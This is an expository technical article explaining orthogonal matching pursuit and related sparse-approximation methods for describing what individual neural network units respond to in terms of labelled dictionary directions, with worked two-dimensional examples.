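# Orthogonal matching pursuit for explaining the input of a neural network unit with interpretable features

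## Units, features and dictionaries

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) is an algorithm for approximating a vector by a weighted sum of a few vectors from a fixed list. It comes from signal processing and dates from the early 1990s. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network compute, use it to approximate vectors from inside a network, with a list of directions that have human-readable labels such as "red" or "ocean beach". When the vector is a neuron's input, or the weights the neuron applies to that input, OMP returns a few labels, each with a coefficient. Researchers hope these labels describe what the neuron responds to.

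### What a unit reads

Neural networks pass information from layer to layer as vectors, which are lists of numbers. A neuron takes a vector x, called the input activation, multiplies each entry by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. The result, w·x + b, is the neuron's pre-activation. A nonlinear function then turns it into the neuron's output. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights w form the reading vector, which stays the same after training, while x changes with every input.

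The product w·x equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. So a neuron responds to one direction in activation space, and any change in x perpendicular to w does not change the response.

Here, "unit" also covers other parts of a network that work in much the same way. An attention head moves information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another. It reads through matrices, so it has many reading vectors, whereas a neuron has one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums of learned directions. A transcoder is similar, but predicts a layer's output from its input. Each feature of an SAE or transcoder has a single reading vector.

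In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, units read from the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each token position has one such vector, which starts out as the embedding of the token. Every layer reads the vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. (A normalisation step sits between the stream and its readers. Up to a scale factor, one can fold it into the weights.)

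The individual coordinates of this vector have no meaning, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Inspecting a neuron's weights one by one therefore doesn't show what the neuron responds to. Finding that out requires expressing w or x in terms of directions that do have meaning. Many neurons also share the stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

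### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

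The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses, and the use of OMP on network units depends on both. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in activation space. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths f₁, f₂, …, the activation is approximately

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is the direction of one feature. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text or image; only the step from feature strengths to activation has to be linear. Word embeddings supply the classic evidence: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The hypothesis may not hold everywhere. Some concepts seem to need several dimensions or a curved region, and a list of single directions breaks such a concept into many pieces.

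According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more feature directions than it has dimensions. These directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap slightly, and an active feature makes others look faintly active too. This is tolerable if few features are active at once.

The illustration in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), three colours in two dimensions, shows why. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −½. When only red is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU removes the two false readings, so red is recovered exactly. When red and green are both present at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. When all three are present at that strength, the vectors cancel and no colour can be recovered.

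Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can find such arrangements by itself. They trained a tiny network to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then recover them, with a ReLU at the output. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and the error weighted some features more heavily than others. With S at zero, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As S rose, it began to store extra features, at first in pairs with exactly opposite directions. Without the ReLU, the network stored no extra features at any sparsity. The results were essentially the same with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

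These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say in the same paper that it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. Later writers mostly take the idea as a working assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition because they are seldom active at the same time, while frequent features may need directions that overlap less with others.

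Substituting the sum above into a neuron's w·x shows that each feature adds its strength times w·dᵢ. When there are more feature directions than dimensions, w cannot be at right angles to all but one of them, so the neuron inevitably responds to some unrelated features.

A neuron can also mix unrelated features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two, so training favours a neuron that mixes two features. A short list of unrelated words may therefore be the correct decomposition of a unit.

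### Sparse approximation and dictionary learning

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, we can try to identify those directions. The terms for this come from signal processing. A dictionary is a fixed list of unit-length directions, called atoms, and usually has more atoms than the space has dimensions. Decomposing a vector means assigning each atom a number, its coefficient, so that the weighted sum of the atoms is close to the vector. The support is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients, and a decomposition is sparse if its support is small.

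With the atoms as columns of a matrix D and the coefficients in a vector α, sparse approximation is the problem

minimise ‖x − Dα‖² subject to at most k nonzero entries in α.

Limiting the number of atoms to k gives the problem a useful answer. A dictionary that spans the space and has more atoms than dimensions can reproduce any vector exactly in infinitely many ways, but most of them use too many atoms to explain anything.

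*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) describes when the best approximation of x with k atoms is easy to find. If all atoms are at right angles to each other, taking the inner product of x with every atom, keeping the k largest in absolute value and setting the rest to zero gives the exact optimum. For general dictionaries the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Trying every subset of atoms is impractical, because a dictionary of 15,000 atoms has about 6 × 10¹⁸ subsets of size five. OMP is one of the shortcuts, and it picks atoms one at a time.

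In sparse approximation somebody supplies D. In dictionary learning D is unknown as well, and one fits it together with the coefficients over a large set of example vectors:

minimise, over D and all αᵢ, the sum of ‖xᵢ − Dαᵢ‖² + λψ(αᵢ)

where ψ is a penalty that grows as more coefficients become active. Dictionary learning contains sparse approximation as an inner step, which is one reason why people mix them up. They differ in where the meaning comes from. Someone who supplies the dictionary can know beforehand what each atom stands for, whereas learned atoms arrive without names.

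For a long time people designed dictionaries by hand. Wavelets, small wave-like patterns at different positions and scales, go back to Alfréd Haar in 1910, and Mairal and colleagues recount the search for sets that suited natural images. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, learned a dictionary from image data instead. They took patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American Northwest and fitted 192 patterns so that a few of them, added together, would reproduce any patch. After about 400,000 presentations the patterns had turned into small oriented edges and bars at various scales, much like the patterns that drive simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals, although the procedure did not specify edges. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997)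 covers the case with more patterns than input dimensions, which is the one that matters for superposition.

Dictionary learning moved from images to language through word embeddings. According to *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025), Arora and colleagues found that the embedding of an ambiguous word is a linear superposition of its senses. Bricken and colleagues then applied dictionary learning, in the form of SAEs, to the joint output of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. They fitted dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Its dictionaries had up to 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Neither study decomposed the input of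 a single unit.

### Where the labels come from

To explain anything, a dictionary needs a label on every atom. Labels come from several sources, which fail in different ways.

CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, offers perhaps the neatest dictionary. Its image and text encoders map into the same space, so anyone can make an atom by embedding a phrase, and the phrase is the label. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) builds its dictionary from the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of web captions, after removing near-duplicates. It also has to subtract the average image embedding and the average text embedding, because image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space. SpLiCE describes the embedding of a whole image, and finds its coefficients with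 a penalty on their size instead of OMP. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) comes closer to single units, using phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts, to describe the directions that individual attention heads in CLIP's image encoder read and write.

A language model's own weights can supply a dictionary. The model's last step multiplies the residual stream by one vector per vocabulary token to score that token as the next word, and these vectors can serve as atoms with the tokens as labels. The input embeddings can too. But both sets of vectors come from the ends of the network, and Elhage and colleagues found that they mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. The remaining dimensions are free for other information, which a vocabulary dictionary presumably describes badly. The Jacobian lens, a newer technique, derives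 a separate vector for each token at the layer under study.

One can also use the frozen decoder directions of a trained SAE, which are the directions it uses to rebuild activations. These come from the network's own activations, so they should fit better than borrowed words, but they have to be labelled afterwards. A person, or nowadays usually a language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a description such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". This description is a guess, and the feature can also fire on text it does not cover. The directions are also not very stable. Gentile and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on similar data produced entirely different dictionaries.

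The easiest option is to store activations. One runs the network on an input whose content is known, keeps the vector that arrives at the layer of interest, scales it to unit length, and labels it with the input. But the vector also captures other properties of the input, such as its grammar and the position of the token. Averaging over many examples helps, as does subtracting one vector from another, such as "woman" from "man" to get a gender direction.

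Finally, directions can come from the weights of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to tell whether a concept is present. The label comes from whoever annotated the training examples, so each new concept requires a labelled dataset. A good probe for "French" will also tilt away from any overlapping feature that would cause errors, so its direction need not be the one along which the network writes "French" into the stream. A probe is a reading vector, so it can mislead when used as a component of x.

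### Why fix the dictionary in advance

A fixed dictionary is attractive mainly because it explains a unit in terms chosen beforehand, so nobody has to look at a new direction and guess what it means. Once the dictionary exists, each new unit needs only a short computation and no training, and the results are comparable because every unit gets the same list of candidates. A fixed dictionary can still include trained directions, such as SAE directions and probes, which take a lot of work to make but only have to be made once, not for each unit. Short explanations also help the reader. Bhalla and colleagues cite a finding that people follow explanations best with fewer than 32 concepts, and they recommend 10 to 30.

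A weighted combination of words can describe a direction more fully than the single closest word. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction representing a red apple. If the dictionary has "red" and "apple" but no "red apple", the nearest match gives half the meaning, while a sum of two atoms can give all of it. If the dictionary also lacks "apple", no algorithm can supply it, and the result will be a neighbouring word or a large unexplained remainder.

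The vector may not be a sum of such atoms at all. Bhalla and colleagues list conditions under which a sparse decomposition of a CLIP embedding exists, without claiming that they hold exactly: the input involves few concepts, the embedding records those concepts and ignores incidental detail, it does so linearly, and the image and text encoders agree. To test linearity, they pasted two images into opposite corners of a blank one and approximated the embedding of the result as a weighted sum of the two original embeddings. On ImageNet photographs the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to the expected even split, but the cosine between the sum and the true embedding was only 0.76. The sum therefore left roughly 40 percent of the squared length unexplained, even though both component images were known. For captions joined end to end, the cosine was 0.88. CLIP embeddings thus seem to be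 only roughly additive, and a dictionary of words should not be expected to do better on an arbitrary vector from the middle of a network.

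## How orthogonal matching pursuit works

### The problem and why exact search fails

OMP is a heuristic for the sparse approximation problem from the previous section, which is to minimise ‖x − Dc‖² with at most k nonzero coefficients in c. For any given set of k atoms, ordinary least squares finds the best coefficients in one calculation. But choosing the best set is NP-hard for dictionaries in general, as Natarajan (1995) proved in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*. Tropp (2004) notes in *Greed is Good* that efficient methods may still exist for particular dictionaries.

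Exact search works on small problems. Jokar and Pfetsch, in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, solved small instances with branch-and-cut, which rules out whole groups of subsets without trying each one, and used the optimal answers to evaluate faster methods. But Mairal and colleagues put the practical limit for exact methods at around 30 atoms, and a dictionary of words has thousands.

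*Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) introduced a greedy alternative, matching pursuit, which finds the atom that best matches the vector, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats with what is left. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) changed the procedure to refit all coefficients after every step, and named the result orthogonal matching pursuit. *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994) also developed an orthogonalised version.

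Tropp traces the idea behind OMP to a 1989 paper by Chen, Billings and Luo, which predates the name. Statisticians have long used much the same procedure, which they call forward selection, to choose the variables in a regression. OMP is itself a regression in which the coordinates of x are the data points and the atoms are the candidate variables.

### The algorithm

OMP starts with an empty support and with the remainder r equal to x. It then repeats these steps:

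1. Correlate: compute the inner product dⱼ·r of every atom with the remainder.
2. Select: add the atom with the largest |dⱼ·r| to the support.
3. Refit: let A be the matrix whose columns are the atoms chosen so far, and recompute all their coefficients by least squares, c = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀx.
4. Update: set r = x − Ac.
5. Stop if the support has k atoms or the remainder is short enough. Otherwise return to step 1.

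Because the selection uses absolute values, the algorithm can also choose an atom that points away from the remainder. That atom enters with a negative coefficient.

The word "orthogonal" refers to the remainder. The atoms themselves can overlap, but after each refit the remainder is at right angles to every atom chosen so far. Substituting the formula for c shows why:

Aᵀr = Aᵀx − AᵀA(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀx = Aᵀx − Aᵀx = 0.

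Every chosen atom therefore has an inner product of zero with the remainder, so OMP cannot choose it again while any other atom has a nonzero product. The same holds for any atom that is a weighted sum of chosen atoms. If a dictionary lists the same direction under two labels, OMP can choose only one of them. The chosen atoms are therefore linearly independent, so the inverse in step 3 exists. Tropp points out that if the dictionary spans an n-dimensional space, the remainder must reach zero after at most n steps.

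Pati and colleagues also derive how much each step gains. Let γ be the part of the new atom d that is perpendicular to the atoms already chosen. Adding d reduces the squared length of the remainder by

(d·r)² / ‖γ‖².

Since γ is at most 1, the reduction is at least (d·r)², so the remainder shrinks at every step as long as some atom overlaps with it. Meaningless directions would also make the error fall, so a falling error is not evidence that the atoms are meaningful.

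OMP never removes an atom it has selected. The refit can change an early atom's coefficient, even to nearly zero, but a bad first choice stays in the support and influences every later choice.

### An example in two dimensions

In a simple two-dimensional example, the atoms are d₁ = (1, 0), labeled "red", d₂ = (0, 1), labeled "round", and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), labeled "tomato". The input shows a red balloon, and its vector is x = d₁ + d₂ = (1, 1).

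In the first step the inner products of x with the three atoms are 1, 1 and 1.4. OMP selects d₃, "tomato", because it overlaps with both of the real components. Its coefficient is 1.4, and the remainder is

(1, 1) − 1.4·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12).

The squared length has fallen from 2 to 0.04, so a single atom explains 98% of it.

In the second step the products are 0.16, −0.12 and 0. OMP selects d₁. The refit has to solve 0.8·c₃ = 1 for the second coordinate and 0.6·c₃ + c₁ = 1 for the first, which gives

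x = 1.25·d₃ + 0.25·d₁.

The remainder is now zero, and the decomposition is "mostly tomato, and a little red". It reproduces x exactly with two atoms, the same number that went into x, but one of them is wrong and "round" is missing.

OMP's choices here are optimal for the problem it approximates. With one atom allowed, d₃ is the best choice, since d₁ or d₂ alone would explain only half of the squared length. With two atoms allowed, any pair from this dictionary can reproduce x exactly, whether as d₁ + d₂, as OMP's answer, or as 1.67·d₃ − 0.33·d₂ (rounded). Even an exhaustive search therefore couldn't single out the correct pair. Tropp quotes a general theorem that combinations of m atoms are all unique only if m is less than half the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms. The spark is 3 in this example, so only one-atom combinations meet this condition. Higher-dimensional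 spaces can allow unique combinations of more atoms, and a later section covers the conditions under which OMP finds the right atoms.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of atoms, k. Every unit then gets an explanation of the same length, which makes units easy to compare, but the quality of the fit varies. The alternative is to stop once the error falls below a set threshold, so the number of atoms varies. In the example, stopping when less than 5% of the squared length remains would return "tomato" alone after the first step.

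Pati and colleagues instead stop when the largest inner product falls below a small positive threshold, since no remaining atom would improve the approximation much. The threshold also keeps OMP from adding an atom that is almost a weighted sum of earlier ones, which would make AᵀA nearly impossible to invert.

One can choose k after the run by plotting the error against the number of atoms. Each support OMP builds contains the previous one, so a run to 30 atoms also gives the solutions for every smaller number. The coefficients don't carry over between these solutions because they change with every refit, as when the coefficient of d₃ fell from 1.4 to 1.25.

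### Cost

Most of the computation is in step 1. For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions and a dictionary of 15,000 atoms, computing all the inner products takes about 61 million multiplications, and 20 steps take about 1.2 billion. A graphics card does that in a fraction of a second. The refit takes less computation because the matrix it inverts has only as many rows as there are chosen atoms. Mairal and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, which is to keep the Cholesky factorisation of AᵀA and extend it by one row per step. The computation per refit then grows with the square of the number of chosen atoms instead of the cube.

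If there are many vectors to decompose, it can save time to compute the inner products between all pairs of atoms once and store them in a table. The program can then use the table to update the products in step 1 without computing the remainder. The table has 225 million entries for 15,000 atoms, which is manageable, but it would have more than 10¹⁵ for the largest SAE dictionaries, which have 34 million directions.

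The refit can increase or reduce the total computation compared with plain matching pursuit, depending on the vector and the dictionary. Pati and colleagues tried both algorithms with a dictionary of 351 wavelets. On one signal, OMP needed far fewer steps but three to eight times as much computation to reach a given error. On another, an exact sum of three atoms, OMP finished in three steps, and plain matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation. For a short explanation of a single unit, both algorithms take little computation.

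### Scaling the atoms and centring the data

OMP compares atoms by their inner products with the remainder, and a longer atom has larger products. All atoms must therefore have the same length, or OMP will favour the longer ones. In the example, doubling d₁ to (2, 0) raises its first product from 1 to 2, ahead of d₃. OMP then selects d₁, is left with (0, 1), selects d₂ and finds the correct support. This result is luck, because doubling d₃ instead would have increased the wrong atom's lead. Directions from a real network, such as vocabulary vectors, can differ in length, so the usual first step is to divide each by its length. A coefficient then measures how far x extends along a direction, in the units of x.

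Centring matters when all activations at a layer share a large common component. For example, if the activations average (10, 0) and one input produces (10.2, 1), OMP on the raw vector selects d₁ first, with a coefficient of 10.2. It will do nearly the same for every other input, so the first atom describes the layer rather than the input. Subtracting the average leaves (0.2, 1), and OMP then selects d₂, which distinguishes this input from others. Atoms can also share a component, especially if they are stored activations or text embeddings, and they then all point in similar directions. SpLiCE, the CLIP method from the previous section, subtracts averages to remove such components. Atoms need rescaling to unit length after centring.

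Centring also changes the question, from what x consists of to how x differs from the average. No part of the pre-activation goes missing, because with μ for the average,

w·x + b = w·(x − μ) + (w·μ + b),

and the last bracket is the same for every input. But any concept that is present in all inputs disappears into that constant, and the decomposition will not name it.

### Top-k and plain matching pursuit

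The simplest alternative to OMP is to take the k atoms with the largest inner products with x, as in a list of the nearest words to a vector. This is exact for perpendicular atoms, but if atoms overlap, it counts the same part of x several times. For k = 2 in the example, it takes d₃ and one of the other two, which tie. With the raw products as coefficients, 1.4·d₃ + 1·d₁ gives (1.84, 1.12), whose squared error of 0.72 is 18 times the error of d₃ alone. A least-squares fit corrects the coefficients but doesn't change which atoms were selected. In a dictionary of words, the top ten for some vector might be "dog", "dogs", "puppy" and seven other near-synonyms. Once OMP has selected "dog", only the parts of the other atoms that "dog" doesn't share count toward their selection.

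Plain matching pursuit does subtract each atom before it looks for the next, but it never revises a coefficient. Its update is

r ← r − (d·r)d,

which makes the remainder perpendicular to the newest atom only. In the example it starts with 1.4·d₃ as OMP does, adds 0.16·d₁, and is left with (0, −0.12). It then needs a third atom and ends at

x = 1.4·d₃ + 0.16·d₁ − 0.12·d₂.

All three atoms are in the support, and "round" has a negative coefficient even though it is present. This happens because the first coefficient was too large given the two atoms selected after it, and plain matching pursuit can only correct it by adding another term.

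Matching pursuit can also return to an old atom, and may do so forever. Pati and colleagues illustrate this with two atoms in the plane, and the numbers above provide another example. If the dictionary has only d₁ and d₃, matching pursuit alternates between them, and every two steps multiply the remainder by 0.36, the square of their cosine. The remainder approaches zero but never reaches it, while OMP finishes in two steps.

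Plain matching pursuit is still used where speed matters more than finding the shortest list of features. For example, *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* builds a dictionary from a language model's stored activations and uses the error from matching pursuit to decide which activations to add.

### Gradient pursuit

Gradient pursuit tries to get most of the benefit of the refit without solving a least-squares problem. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Gradient Pursuits*, keep the selection rule of OMP and replace the refit with one step downhill. With A again holding the chosen atoms, including the new one, they compute

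g = Aᵀr, v = Ag, t = (r·v)/(v·v),

and then change the coefficients by t·g and the remainder by −t·v. The vector g is the direction in which the error falls fastest, and step 1 has already computed its entries. The number t is the best step length in that direction. So all chosen coefficients move together at each step, at a cost close to that of plain matching pursuit.

One step does not usually reach the least-squares solution, so the remainder is only roughly perpendicular to the chosen atoms, and an old atom can be selected again. Blumensath and Davies allow this on purpose. A large product between the remainder and an old atom indicates that the coefficients are still off, and adjusting them again then helps more than adding a new atom. In the two-dimensional example, gradient pursuit matches plain matching pursuit for two steps. At the third step it also selects d₂ and reaches roughly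 1.35·d₃ + 0.16·d₁ − 0.07·d₂, with a small remainder. Blumensath and Davies get better approximations by using an approximate conjugate gradient as the step direction, and an exact conjugate-gradient version reproduces OMP.

The savings matter for millions of activations, but much less for a few thousand units. In 2024 research notes by Conmy, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Lewis Smith used gradient pursuit to compute new coefficients for the dictionaries of trained SAEs, partly because it suits accelerator chips.

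### The lasso

The lasso gives up the limit on the number of atoms and puts a price on the size of the coefficients:

minimise ½‖x − Dc‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …).

For a large enough λ, many coefficients become exactly zero. The problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and the solution does not depend on the order in which atoms are considered. An atom that looks good early can still drop out. However, the penalty shrinks every coefficient towards zero, including those of atoms that belong in the answer. With perpendicular atoms, the lasso moves each surviving coefficient exactly λ closer to zero. A common remedy is to keep the selected atoms and refit their coefficients by least squares. Getting exactly ten atoms is also less direct than with orthogonal matching pursuit, because one has to try values of λ until ten survive.

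On the example, the lasso fails in the same way as OMP. For λ = 0.2 it returns 1.125·d₃ + 0.125·d₁, which is OMP's answer with each coefficient 0.125 smaller. Above λ = 0.4 it returns d₃ alone. Basis pursuit, a related method that requires an exact fit and minimises the sum of absolute coefficients, also gives a wrong answer, because that sum is 1.5 for OMP's answer and 2 for the correct one. The error here therefore comes from the dictionary rather than from OMP's greedy selection, since including d₃ allows x to be written with a smaller sum of absolute coefficients than the correct answer has.

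Basis pursuit and OMP differ on harder problems, and neither is consistently better in the literature. In 2004 Tropp wrote that the evidence favoured basis pursuit for accuracy and OMP for simplicity and speed. In 2008 Blumensath and Davies noted that greedy methods such as OMP can sometimes do better.

### Non-negative coefficients and shared supports

Non-negative OMP considers only atoms with a positive inner product and keeps every coefficient at or above zero when it refits. It stops when no atom has a positive inner product left. A refit can remove an earlier atom by setting its coefficient to zero. The restriction suits activations if features are either absent or present to some degree, since "minus 0.3 witch" is hard to interpret as part of an input. It suits reading vectors less well, because a neuron can respond less when a concept is present, and a negative coefficient expresses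 that directly. In the example, the restriction doesn't change the result because both coefficients, 1.25 and 0.25, are positive.

Simultaneous OMP decomposes several vectors at once and forces them to share a support. It selects the atom with the largest total overlap, for instance the sum of |dⱼ·rᵢ| over all remainders rᵢ, and then refits each vector separately. This can correct errors that cannot be detected from a single vector. If we add a second vector y = 2d₁ − 2d₂ = (2, −2) to the example, the summed products are 3 for d₁, 3 for d₂ and 1.8 for d₃. The method therefore selects d₁ or d₂ first, then the other, and recovers the true support. The second vector helps because it combines the same two atoms in different proportions, whereas a multiple of x would not have changed the selection. The many reading vectors of an attention head, or activations from several inputs that share a concept,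 are natural candidates for decomposing together. If the vectors do not share their atoms, the shared support will fit all of them badly.

### IP-OMP

In *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*, Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal derived another variant, with a different selection rule, from information pursuit. This strategy resembles the game of twenty questions. At each turn, you ask the question whose answer you expect to be most informative about the target, given the answers so far. COMP, a version for attention heads that a later section covers, also changes the selection rule.

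To apply this to a fixed vector, they introduce a random vector Z whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. The target is x·Z, and the available questions are the values dⱼ·Z, one for each atom. After some answers, the uncertainty (entropy) that remains about the target is

½ ln(2πe‖r‖²),

where r is the remainder of x after a least-squares fit to the atoms asked about. Learning about the target and shrinking the remainder are therefore the same thing. The best next question is the atom with the largest value of

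|γⱼ·r| / (‖γⱼ‖‖r‖),

where γⱼ is the part of dⱼ perpendicular to the atoms already chosen. Since γⱼ·r equals dⱼ·r, the only difference from OMP is the division by ‖γⱼ‖ (‖r‖ is the same for all atoms). Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the result IP-OMP.

Pati and colleagues' formula for the gain per step shows that the division makes IP-OMP select the atom that will leave the smallest remainder after the refit. OMP instead selects the atom that overlaps most with the remainder before the refit. Other researchers had already found IP-OMP's rule by minimizing the remainder after the refit, so the rule has several names, including orthogonal least squares and another that Rebollo-Neira and Lowe gave it in *Optimised Orthogonal Matching Pursuit Approach*. Mairal and colleagues call it OMP, so comparing results requires checking which rule a program uses.

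The division can favor an atom that nearly duplicates ones already selected, because its γ is short. Such an atom may then need a large coefficient, whose effect other atoms have to cancel. In the two-dimensional example, the rules differ only in that IP-OMP scores d₁ and d₂ equally at the second step, after selecting d₃.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the two rules on random dictionaries, with 1,000 trials per setting, and found that both had almost the same rate of correct recovery, whether or not there was noise. They also cite a theorem by Soussen and colleagues that, for a given dictionary and a given set of its atoms, if either rule recovers every combination of those atoms in as many steps as there are atoms in the set, so does the other. However, they report earlier findings that IP-OMP does better when atoms are strongly correlated. A dictionary of related words is probably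 closer to that case than to a random dictionary.

Their application decomposes CLIP's embedding of a whole image, not the input of one unit. The atoms are embeddings of phrases that the language model GPT-3 listed as typical of each image class. A linear classifier predicts the class from the coefficients. With the same number of concepts, this was more accurate on three of five datasets than a method that trains a network to choose the concepts. Decomposing all 1.28 million ImageNet training images on one graphics card took about 6 hours with 10 atoms per image and about 40 hours with 50, or roughly 17 and 110 milliseconds per image.

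Individual decompositions mix phrases that fit the picture with phrases that don't. In a nine-atom decomposition of a tiger photograph, the atoms with positive coefficients include "black and white striped fur" and "prey animal", and those with negative coefficients include "salty flavor" and "witch". For an aircraft carrier, "originated in Sussex, England" has a large coefficient, although the classifier gives it very little weight. A large coefficient means that the atom helped to rebuild the vector, which a phrase can do without describing anything in the picture.

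## Three ways to decompose a unit's input

OMP approximates whatever vector it is given, so explaining a unit's input starts with choosing one. One can decompose the input activation x, which changes with every input, or the unit's reading vector w, which is fixed. One can also decompose neither and instead try to predict the unit's pre-activation over many inputs. These three approaches can give different results even for the same unit, input and dictionary.

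### The targets

Decomposing the input activation means running OMP on x for one particular input:

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + r,

where r is the remainder. Taking the product of both sides with w splits the unit's response in the same way (the constant b comes later):

w·x = c₁(w·d₁) + c₂(w·d₂) + … + w·r.

Each term cᵢ(w·dᵢ) is the contribution of one atom, the amount of the atom in the input times the unit's response to it. An atom with a large coefficient can therefore contribute nothing, if w·dᵢ is zero. OMP does not use w here, so all neurons in a layer share one decomposition of x and differ only in the factors w·dᵢ.

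Decomposing the reading vector means running OMP on w instead:

w = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + ρ,

w·x = a₁(d₁·x) + a₂(d₂·x) + … + ρ·x.

This decomposition needs no data, and its coefficients hold for every input. The factor dᵢ·x is the projection of x onto the atom dᵢ. It can differ from the amount of concept i in x, because other concepts that overlap with dᵢ also change it. A negative aᵢ means the response falls as this projection grows, if ρ·x and the projections onto the other chosen atoms stay the same. If atoms overlap, moving x along dᵢ also changes the other projections, so the response may not fall.

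The last option is to collect the activations x that reach the unit on many inputs, then use regression to look for a few atoms dᵢ for which a weighted sum of the projections dᵢ·x best predicts w·x on average.

| Target | Needs | Applies to | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input activation x | one input | that input, for all units in the layer | Which concepts in this input raised or lowered the unit's response? |
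| Reading vector w | weights only | that unit, on any input | Which directions is the unit tuned to? |
| Pre-activation over a dataset | weights and many inputs | that unit, on similar data | Which concepts predict the unit's response on this kind of data? |

### A short remainder can hold the whole response

OMP makes r short, but it does not make w·r small, and w·r is the part of the response that a decomposition of x leaves unexplained. The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows how much the two can differ. The atoms were d₁ = (1, 0) for "red", d₂ = (0, 1) for "round" and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for "tomato", and the input was x = (1, 1). Suppose a neuron has the reading vector w = (0.8, −0.6) and no bias, so its pre-activation is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

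After one step, OMP approximates x as 1.4·d₃, which explains 98% of the squared length of x. But w·d₃ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so "tomato" contributes nothing to this neuron's response. The whole response comes from the remainder, r = (0.16, −0.12), which is exactly 0.2 times w and gives w·r = 0.2.

In general, the unexplained part can be at most

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖‖r‖.

This is a weak guarantee because w·x is usually also small compared with ‖w‖‖x‖. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If w and x have that cosine, and the remainder holds 2% of the squared length of x, the bound allows an error nine times as large as w·x. Guaranteeing an error below 10% would require a remainder with less than about 2.4 millionths of the squared length, which a short list of atoms can't realistically achieve. For a neuron that responds strongly, with a cosine of 0.5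 between w and x, the same 2% remainder can cause an error of at most 28%.

The worst case is unusual. If r pointed in a random direction relative to w, the typical error for the weakly responding neuron would be around 14%. But r isn't random, because it consists of whatever the chosen atoms don't capture, so a neuron that responds to something missing from the dictionary will tend to have a large w·r.

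Because r is perpendicular to every chosen atom, only the part of w that is also perpendicular to them affects w·r. If a neuron's reading vector w is a weighted sum of the chosen atoms, then w·r is zero and none of the neuron's response is left unexplained, however long r is. The remainder can also be meaningful itself. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses OMP to remove distracting concepts from the text vector of a target concept, then keeps the remainder, rescaled to unit length, as a purer version of the target.

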